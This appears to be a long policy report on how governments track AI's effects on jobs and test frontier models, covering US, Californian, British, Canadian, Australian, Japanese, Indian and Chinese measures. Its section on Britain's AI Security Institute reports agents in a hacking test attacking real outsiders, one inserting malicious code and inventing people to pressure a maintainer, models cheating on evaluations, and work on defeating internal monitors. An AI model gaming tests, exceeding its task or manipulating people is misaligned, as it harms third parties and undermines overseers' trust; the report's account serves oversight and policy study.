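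A second score measured how complex the exposed activities were in each job, because the Council assumed that AI would replace people more easily in simple work and assist them in complex work. Architects and engineers were the most exposed group, with about 90 per cent above the exposure threshold, but only 4 per cent also had low complexity scores. The Council described workers whose jobs combined high exposure with low complexity as potentially vulnerable. These workers were most concentrated in office support and transport, and were disproportionately women and people without a four-year degree.

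The scores rise smoothly across occupations, with no natural break between exposed and unexposed jobs. If the Council had set the threshold at the top third of occupations, it would have reported a larger share of workers from the same data. The Council acknowledged this and found that the broad differences between groups of workers remained under other reasonable thresholds, so those comparisons are more reliable than the 20 per cent figure. The Fox Business headline *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI* also misreports that figure. As the article explains, 20 per cent were highly exposed, and 10 per cent were both highly exposed and potentially vulnerable.

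### Why exposure does not measure job loss

Airline pilots are among the workers most exposed to AI on the Council's list, because AI might perform activities that are important to flying. The exposure score does not measure whether airlines would want to replace their pilots, or whether regulators and passengers would let them.

It also leaves out how employers and customers respond. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, clients may buy more of it, and a law firm may hire more staff. Workers may move to tasks that AI does badly, or to occupations that do not exist yet. The Council cites an estimate that about 60 per cent of work is in job titles that did not exist in 1940. For these reasons it did not forecast total employment, and it said its method could not predict when any effects would arrive.

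The Council looked for early signs of job losses by comparing each industry's employment growth in 2023 with its trend from 2007 to 2019. It found little evidence that growth had slowed in industries with more workers exposed to AI. Employment had grown more slowly in potentially vulnerable occupations than in others for nearly two decades. Ordinary computers could have caused most of that difference, and the Council conceded that it could not separate their effect from AI's.

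The Council found that exposure was lowest among workers under 25, many of whom have temporary service jobs, and that the share in potentially vulnerable jobs rose with age. By 2026, however, many researchers were more concerned about young people who could not get a first office job. O*NET rates each occupation as a whole, so a trainee accountant gets the same score as a senior one, although AI may take over the trainee's tasks first.

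Heck, who testified before the Senate committee responsible for labour, described a related danger, the loss of "gateway" jobs such as bookkeeping and customer service, from which people move on to better-paid work. Half of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway jobs. If these jobs disappear, some of the people harmed will never have held one, so layoff counts will not include them.

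The Council's list of 16 activities also reflected what it expected of AI in 2024. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) used AI models to assess individual tasks, producing scores that can change as the technology improves, and compared those scores with recent changes in employment and working hours. This is closer to what a continuing review needs, but the scores still depend on what AI could do in an occupation rather than on which employers were using it.

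### Advice that employers could ignore

The Labor Department published its principles for employers in May 2024. Its best practices, which included the specific steps the order had called for, followed on 16 October, more than five months late. The Department's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* advises companies to involve workers in decisions about AI, be open about how they use it, and help staff whose jobs it changes. *DOL issues guidance on AI and employee well-being*, a summary by the law firm Constangy, quotes the Department's statement that the guidance is "non-binding" and changes no statute or regulation. Other agencies only had to "consider" using their own programmes to encourage its adoption.

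Section 6 also required the Department to remind employers who use AI to monitor staff that they must still pay them for all hours worked. This duty comes from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, so employers had to comply before the reminder and would still have to comply if a later administration withdrew it.

The U.S. Department of Labor published its AI best practices three months before Trump repealed the 2023 order. Its announcement, *Department of Labor releases AI Best Practices roadmap for developers, employers*, now carries a general notice that some older releases may not reflect current policy.

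### 2025: more training, and a promise of research

Trump's first workforce directive on AI, Executive Order 14277 of 23 April 2025, was mainly about education and did not commission a study of job losses. It set up a White House task force to arrange partnerships with companies on teaching materials for schools and to fund teacher training. According to CHRO Association's *New executive order focused on building AI talent*, it also told the Labor Department to develop apprenticeships in AI-related occupations and encourage states to spend federal training money on AI skills.

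The Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to a labour-market review. It proposed a research hub in the Labor Department that would regularly analyse AI's effect on workers and plan for different scenarios. The department's *US Department of Labor applauds President Trump's 'AI Action Plan'* lists the subjects as AI adoption, job creation, displacement and wages. The plan also called for rapid retraining of people who had lost their jobs to AI, guidance on helping workers whose jobs were at risk, and trials of new routes into entry-level work.

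The plan told the statistical agencies to do the analysis with data they already collected, such as the Census Bureau's survey of whether businesses use AI. It gave them no new power to require answers.

The U.S. Department of Labor launched the hub under the name AI Workforce Hub and describes it as a research and development laboratory that combines public and private data. The department's *AI Workforce Hub* names 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights. They include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which can see how customers use their models, and LinkedIn and Indeed, which carry job advertisements. Workday and UKG, also partners, sell software that many employers use for payroll and personnel records. Together, these companies could supply nearly all the data a good study needs.

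The partners have made commitments but are under no legal duty, so a company whose figures look bad could share less. The customers of 41 organisations are also not a representative sample of American employers, and Anthropic is not one of the partners. In July 2026, a year after the Action Plan, the hub's website described its purpose and partners but gave no findings. The Department would not have to act if the hub reported that AI is destroying jobs.

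### Retraining money under statutes that do not mention AI

Meanwhile, the Department of Labor was changing how it spent training money. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) explains that none of the statutes behind the Department's training programmes explicitly mentions AI. The main statute, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, distributes much of the money to states by formula, and state and local bodies decide how to use it within the Act's rules.

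The Department has therefore relied on encouragement for these grants, issuing two documents that states need not follow to receive the federal money. The first, in August 2025, explained to states how existing career services could cover AI skills for people who needed them to get or keep a job. The second, an 11-page AI literacy framework issued in February 2026, describes what people should learn about AI and how to teach it. It recommends teaching AI in the context of a particular industry or occupation, and building skills such as judgement and communication alongside it.

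Competitive grants give the Department more freedom because it can write some of the criteria itself. In August 2025 it offered grants for training in priority industries, including shipbuilding, nuclear energy and the construction of AI infrastructure. Four of the 14 winners targeted AI-related sectors. Such training may help electricians get work at data centres, but it is less useful to copywriters who have lost clients to chatbots.

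The Rapid Reskill grants of June 2026 are aimed more directly at displaced workers. They belong to an existing programme that has usually helped areas hit by a particular event, such as a mass layoff. For these grants, the Department told applicants they did not need to document such an event, because the "broad and accelerating economic transformation driven by AI" qualified. Any part of the country could apply. Trainees need not have lost their jobs to AI or be training for jobs that involve it.

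This means laid-off workers do not have to prove that software caused their layoffs, which may be impossible. It also means the grants will provide little evidence about AI's effect on jobs. A town that lost a furniture factory could qualify on the same terms as one that lost a call centre, and the number of people retrained would not show how many AI had displaced. When the Department in effect declared a national disruption, its research hub had not yet reported one.

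Congress could write AI into the training statutes, which would make the policy more permanent, or leave the statutes general so that agencies can adapt. The Congressional Research Service presents both as reasonable options. Under the present approach, a future Labor Secretary could drop AI from the next round of grants without asking Congress.

### California's order and Britain's new unit

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-6-26 on 21 May 2026. Like a presidential order, it directs the government's own agencies. It places no immediate duties on private employers, according to *Executive Order N-6-26*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The order is more precise than the federal directives about who must produce what and when.

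Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) lists the deadlines in the order. Within 90 days, by 19 August, three agencies had to report on early warning signs of job losses, and the state's employment department had to launch a dashboard of AI's effects by sector. Within 180 days, by 17 November, the labour agency had to advise on using the state's layoff-notice law as an early-warning system. It also had to review severance pay and a scheme that tops up workers' wages when an employer cuts hours to avoid layoffs. Twice a year until the end of 2027, the employment department must summarise what businesses report about technology's role in their hiring decisions.

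The dashboard uses unemployment insurance data, which gives California an advantage over the federal hub. Employers must report each worker's wages to the state every quarter, so officials have figures for nearly all employers without relying on voluntary reporting. But these records generally do not include a worker's occupation or show whether the employer uses AI. The dashboard might show that advertising agencies had cut 5 per cent of their staff, but not whether AI, a recession or a lost client was responsible.

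The twice-yearly feedback could help explain such a fall, but executives may not give the real reason. An executive who cut staff because of poor sales may credit AI instead, which sounds better to investors. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting the remaining staff.

California's findings lead to recommendations, which do not take effect automatically. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) lists the policies under consideration, including severance standards, employee ownership and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in investments as well as a wage. The legislature would generally have to approve new duties on employers. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to continue the reports for the rest of that year.

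Britain's government announced its AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. The unit works across departments and takes advice from a panel of people from business, universities and trade unions. It monitors how AI affects the economy and jobs, and is meant to tell ministers when a new policy is needed. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, so it has no power of its own to demand employers' records. The Office for National Statistics can compel businesses to answer some surveys under a 1947 statute, but its regular survey of business conditions, which asks about AI, is voluntary. Ministers decide what to do with the unit's advice, and no set level of job loss obliges them to act.

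### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The most discussed American estimate of late 2026 came from outside government. In November the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group and one of the federal hub's partners, published a report with the non-profit RAISE US. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report's main finding is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would have predicted.

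The researchers estimated that there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. The actual number was about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

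The paper suggests AI as one cause of the gap, but it also names two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. All three overlap in time. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and white-collar employment was falling from April 2023. Few companies can have reorganised their office work around a chatbot within five months, so AI is unlikely to explain the first part of the decline. It could still explain much of the later decline, as models improved and more companies used them.

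A gap measured against a trend reflects everything that has changed since the trend ended, and its size is sensitive to the trend itself. The shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the predicted total, built up over nearly seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year anyway, for example because the population was ageing, that would account for the whole gap.

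*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute's report, also contains better evidence about AI, because it compares industries over the same period. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, it had barely changed. Higher interest rates affected every industry, so they cannot easily explain the difference by themselves. But industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, may also have hired too many people in 2021 or depend more on cheap borrowing. The report's subtitle refers to AI "narrowing the first rung of office careers", which is more confident than its cautious discussion of what caused the 1.5 million gap.

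RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, founded it to develop training and other help for workers. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it started with more than $500 million and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A large estimate of lost jobs supports the case for its programmes, though it is bad publicity for the AI companies. The interpretation deserves more suspicion than the employment totals, which anyone can check against official statistics.

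### Linking AI use to hiring

To separate AI from the other causes, a review would need data on which firms use AI, when they started and for which tasks, and on whom each firm hires over time. For example, two similar insurers might each hire 100 claims clerks a year. One then introduces an AI system and hires 60 the next year, while the other does not and hires 85. Both faced the same interest rates, so the second firm's drop of 15 is a rough measure of what would have happened without AI. The first firm's additional drop of 25 is an estimate of AI's effect there.

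Even this comparison could mislead. The first insurer may have bought the system because it already planned to shrink. Or AI may have let it lower its prices and take customers from its rival, causing some of the rival's job losses too. Researchers can reduce such errors by comparing thousands of firms over several years, but only if they can match the records.

At present each source covers a part of the problem.

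| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance records | Each worker's employer and quarterly pay | Usually the occupation, and any use of AI |
| Layoff notices | Large planned layoffs | Jobs that employers never fill |
| Job advertisements | The roles and skills employers want | Whether they hired anyone |
| Census Bureau business surveys | Whether a firm uses AI | Which of its workers are affected |
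| AI developers' usage records | The tasks people give to a model | What the employer did with the time saved |

The *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, concluded in May 2026 that the data needed to track AI's effects in real time did not exist at the necessary scale or quality. SCSP ran the task force with Nvidia. *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up*, published by the think tank Brookings in September 2026, warns that standard statistics can struggle to capture jobs created by new technology. Official figures could therefore record lost jobs sooner than the new ones that replace them.

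Some of the matching could happen without a new law. The Census Bureau already links workers to employers using wage records that states supply, and it separately asks firms about AI. A President could order the Bureau to prioritise combining the two, subject to confidentiality rules and its agreements with the states. The combined data would still omit most workers' occupations, and the Bureau's most frequent survey on AI is voluntary.

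### What the bills in Congress would require

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a Senate bill introduced in December 2025. It would establish the research hub in law for four years, so that a Labor Secretary could not simply close it, but would give it no extra money. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have to add or improve questions in five surveys about how intensively people use AI and how it changes their work. The Census Bureau would also run a trial that followed workers as they moved between occupations, unless it found that the cost greatly outweighed the value.

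Only one part of the bill would directly require private employers to report. Federal law already requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under the bill, if AI was a substantial factor in the layoff, the notice would also have to identify the type of AI, estimate the percentage of job losses due to it, and describe any retraining the employer had offered. The bill would accept a good-faith estimate, which is sensible because the percentage is hard to calculate, but employers could give estimates that suit them. The requirement also wouldn't cover the problem that the Burning Glass report describes, because companies don't have to give notice when they decide not to hire.

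Under the bill, sharing data on how companies use AI would remain voluntary. Developers and employers could submit anonymised information, which the government could use for statistics but not for regulation or antitrust cases. That protection may persuade more companies to take part. The Labor Department would have to check the submitted data for bias, which is also a problem with the existing hub's data.

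Another Senate bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would come closer to measuring the hiring that doesn't happen because of AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. Employers would still judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, but the Labor Department would at least have figures for hiring as well as layoffs.

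Unlike the Council's 2024 study, the PREPARE Act would test whether officials' predictions were right. The government would publish employment forecasts two, four and eight years ahead for at least 15 occupations. Each forecast would normally give a range, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of what forecasters expected. Once the actual figures were available, the Labor Department would have to score the forecasts and compare them with those from a simpler method, such as extending the past trend.

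Neither bill would start payments to workers when job losses reached a set level. Congress did this for ordinary unemployment in a 1970 law, under which jobless people in a state can get extra weeks of benefit once the unemployment rate among insured workers reaches 5 per cent and is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. This rule works because states count benefit claims every week. A graduate who never gets a first job usually cannot file a claim, so a similar rule for AI would need a different measure.

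## Governments that act by ministerial decision: Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and India

A prime minister usually has a majority in parliament and can pass an AI law more easily than an American President can. Even so, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and India have dealt with frontier models mainly through institutes, plans and guidelines that ministers created themselves.

Ministers can open and staff an office inside a department, instruct civil servants, and sign agreements with companies or other governments without a new act. Parliament approves the department's budget each year but does not usually vote on individual offices. Ministers cannot, however, create a legal duty for a private company. English judges settled this in 1610, when they told James I that he could not create a new offence by proclamation. The steel companies won their case against Truman on much the same principle.

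The limits on what ministers can do without a statute vary a little by country. In 2012 Australia's High Court held that the federal government needed a statute to pay for chaplains in schools, even though Parliament had voted the money. The ruling left ministers free to run their own departments, which probably includes running a small testing institute. India's Supreme Court decided in 1955 that the state of Punjab could publish school textbooks without a law, because doing so took away nobody's rights. Japan's constitution forbids the Cabinet to put penalties in its orders unless a statute authorises them. Without a statute, ministers in these countries can offer to test a developer's model but cannot punish a developer that declines.

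### Britain's institute and its access to models

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies share information with it voluntarily.

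Developers had reasons to agree. Testing models for weapons risks requires classified knowledge that governments hold, so a developer that gives the institute access may learn of a danger before its customers do. It also earns some goodwill from ministers who might otherwise legislate.

The department employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, according to AISI (2024). By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release.

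Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would make the testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced such a bill by early December 2026. Kyle could change the institute itself without a vote, and in February 2025 he renamed it the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on crime and national security. The institute stopped studying bias, which the 2023 paper had listed among the institute's priorities.

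Access still depends on agreements. The institute extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Some of its work goes beyond testing finished models, and in July 2026 AISI reported on its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their AI systems. A company can refuse to take part, or allow a test and then restrict what the public learns from it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

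### What the institute found in 2026

Most of the institute's striking results in 2026 concerned hacking. It tests models partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent must break into over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks. The institute also found that the length of hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

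Models with freely downloadable weights trailed leading closed models in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and by four to seven months as of July 2026. This limits what any access agreement can achieve, because defenders warned about a closed model have only that long before anyone can download something similar.

Two of the findings are about testing itself. Evaluators normally cap how much computing power an agent can spend on a task, and the institute showed that raising the cap changes how capable the model appears. On 21 July the institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations by reaching the answer in a way the testers had not intended. Cheating can make a model look better at hacking than it is. It is also a sign that an agent may ignore the boundaries of an exercise, and the institute saw an example of this on its own machines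 a week later.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a research system. AI agents taking a routine hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused to accept the code. The institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

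The test comprised 122 runs across seven models. Agents went beyond their task in ten runs, taking 19 actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not independent evidence of how often models do this.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did both to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. The institute admits that it had once judged open internet access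 an acceptable risk and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch a test in progress. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

Whether the model knew it was dealing with real people is harder to settle. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described experiments that repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for anyone deciding whether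 to trust an agent with real systems, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do as much damage as one that knows its targets are real.

State testers, including CAISI in the United States, need unusually dangerous versions of a model, which creates a problem for every government that asks for early access. A right to examine such models is safer if it comes with rules on how the examiner contains them. Britain's institute wrote its own rules. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, is introducing real-time monitoring and adds checks that a task can be solved as intended. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for behaviour it might have missed.

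The institute handled the disclosure well. On 4 August, a week after the alert, it published an account that listed its own mistakes. But it chose its outside reviewer, the non-profit evaluator METR, and was itself negotiating the scope of the review. An inspector with a legal right to see the records would be more convincing, particularly if someone had been hurt.

The agreements remained in place. Anthropic said it looked forward to learning more with the institute, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and both published investigations on 23 October. By the end of September, the institute had also tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it attempted this kind of attack more often than the company's earlier models.

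### Burnham's four guardrails

Labour's Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and appointed Kanishka Narayan as the UK's first dedicated AI minister (University of Salford, *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI Minister*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

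He relied on a letter that the institute's two directors had sent him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In a passage he read aloud, they warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They said they were highly uncertain about this and about whether AI could ever build better AI without human help. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

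Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
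- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham suggested to the committee that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. If a developer agreed, they could see models that it did not plan to release. The American order of June 2026 does not cover such models. None of the four guardrails is mandatory yet. Burnham has "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

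He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Such a committee can settle disputes between departments and commit them all to a policy, which is useful when the officials responsible for testing, cyber defence and employment work for different ministers. It cannot instruct companies, and the next Prime Minister can abolish it. A more substantial step was the latest Budget, which provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review.

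### Principles before a bill

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive act and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Two days earlier, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

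When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for such a bill. The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover data centres and require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham acknowledged that this bill does not fully deal with AI.

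There is a case for his order of doing things. Most frontier developers are American, and one that disliked a British law could release its models in Britain late or not at all. Rules that many countries shared would be harder to avoid and cheaper to follow. Britain can also offer other governments the experience of AISI's testers, which few of them can match.

But agreement may come too late. Burnham is aiming for the G20 summit of November 2027, a year after a letter about AI companies already using AI to build their next models. He conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not treaties. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, the plan has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. When Burnham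 took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) predicted that he would struggle to balance domestic priorities with a worsening international situation.

The argument for waiting is also weaker for some powers than for others. Britain might reasonably want allies before claiming a right to block a model that the rest of the world could use. But it needs no foreign agreement to require incident reports from companies operating in Britain, and California already requires such reports. For a legal right of access to models, the strength of the argument falls between these two cases, because the institute gets most of what it asks for, and a developer forced to cooperate might offer only what the law demanded.

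### Canada: rules for departments, and a separate institute

Canada has the oldest binding directive in this group, but it binds only the government itself. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that manages the public service, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and required departments to comply by April 2020. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

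Before using such a system, a department answers a published questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects. A tool that sorts routine enquiries might be on the lowest level, while one that recommends refusing people permission to stay in the country would be much higher. On the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments have to publish the assessment and explain decisions to the people affected. The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to bring older systems into line.

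The directive affects a company only if it sells to the federal government. Departments that buy proprietary software must keep the right to examine and test it, so a supplier cannot refuse testing of that product and keep the contract. The directive was not written with the dangers of frontier models in mind.

Canada launched an AI safety institute, also abbreviated CAISI, in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It carries out and funds research but has no power to require developers to hand over a model. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Both the directive and the institute began under Justin Trudeau and remained in place after Mark Carney succeeded him in March 2025, but Carney came from the same party.

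### Australia: an institute in place of guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's Labor government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. A few days before the plan, in November, ministers announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding. The institute is meant to examine new models and tell regulators where existing laws fall short.

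By 25 May 2026, the Australian institute and its British counterpart had signed an agreement on good practice in evaluation and on sharing research. The agreement commits only the two institutes, and developers can refuse to let the Australian one test their models. Labor has governed since 2022, so the institute has not yet been through a change of government.

Britain made a similar arrangement with Germany on 30 June 2026, a joint statement on developing advanced AI safely and understanding its risks. The statement commits the two governments to work together and places no duty on German or British companies.

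### Japan: a statute without penalties

Japan did pass a law, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025. The Act created a headquarters made up of the whole Cabinet under the Prime Minister and required it to draw up a national plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. The plan covers research, the use of AI in government and industry, and a stronger role for the AI safety institute that Japan set up in February 2024.

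The Act requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty for those that do not. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. A developer that refused to have its model tested would therefore face no fine, but it would be ignoring a legal expectation and risking its standing with officials whose goodwill it may need. Japanese companies have traditionally taken such guidance seriously. A foreign developer with few staff or assets in Japan may take it less seriously.

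The Act passed under Shigeru Ishiba, and the Cabinet adopted the plan under Sanae Takaichi, who replaced him in October 2025. Both belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, so this too was a change of leader within the same party. A later Cabinet could rewrite the plan at any time, but it would need parliament's consent to abolish the headquarters or the duty to have a plan.

### India: an approval rule that lasted two weeks

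On 1 March 2024 India's information technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable AI models, or models still being tested, to the public. Developers and investors objected, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require this. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement. The first version was the shortest-lived of the instruments in these five countries and the closest to a licence for releasing models.

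The ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are much more cautious. They recommend voluntary measures and reliance on existing laws, without a separate AI statute for now. They propose a group of senior officials to coordinate policy and give a technical role to the country's AI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other research bodies that ministers announced in January 2025. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer can decline a test. Narendra Modi's government, in power since 2014, wrote them, so they have not been through a change of government either.

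The same ministry can be strict where an older statute gives it the power. In February 2026 it used the Information Technology Act of 2000 to make platforms label AI-generated images, audio and video. But the rules concern what platforms publish and give the government no access to frontier models.

### Whether an institution outlasts an order

Supporters of bodies like AISI argue that an institution with money and staff is harder to cancel than an order. A new President revoked the American reporting duty with a signature, whereas a minister who wants to close an institute has to dismiss people, end its agreements with companies, and give up a source of advice that other departments use. Its staff can also prove valuable to a government that did not create the institute. Burnham told MPs that Sunak, a Conservative, deserved credit for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

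Britain is the only one of the five countries whose institute has been through a change of governing party. This is weak evidence that such bodies last, because Labour supported testing frontier models before it took office and had promised to do more of it. The institute might have survived even with a quarter of the staff. The American case is better evidence, because the Trump administration disliked what the US AI Safety Institute stood for but kept it under another name.

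In both countries, ministers could also change an institute's work while keeping its staff. AISI stopped studying bias in 2025 because a minister preferred other subjects, and its expertise gave it no right to object. A campaigner against discriminatory software might see this as the end of a programme, even if an employee of the institute saw continuity.

Governments do sometimes close bodies that have their own staff. Britain's Labour government set up the Sustainable Development Commission in 2000 to advise on and scrutinise environmental policy. A Conservative-led coalition withdrew its funding in 2010, and it shut the following March. The Canadian directive has lasted since 2019 with no institute of its own, probably because permanent officials at the Treasury Board administer it and departments have built it into their routines. Staff do seem to help an instrument last, but they can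 work in an ordinary government office, and they help most when new ministers want the work done anyway.

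## Executive rules backed by statute: China, South Korea and the European Union

Officials can require cooperation from developers when a legislature has given them the power to do so. In China, South Korea and the European Union, laws set general duties and penalties and leave the executive to write the binding detail, such as a compute threshold or a list of tests. A developer that ignores these rules can be fined or lose the right to offer its product, whereas one that turns down Britain's institute loses some goodwill.

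Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 operations and wants to offer it to the public in China, South Korea and the European Union. This amount of compute is less than a third of the threshold for reporting under the 2023 American order.

### Getting a chatbot approved in China

China has no general AI statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These rules are based on four laws, which cover cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. Since 15 August 2023 they have applied to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies that only research a model or use it internally are exempt.

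The developer first has to work out whether its chatbot needs a security assessment. The April 2023 draft would have required one for every service offered to the public, but the final version covers only services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would need an assessment, but a tool for designing circuit boards might not.

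The developer then tests its data and its model against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The developer must sample every source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must pass.

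To test the model itself, the developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people judge them and when software does. The developer also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

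The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The questions the model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs.

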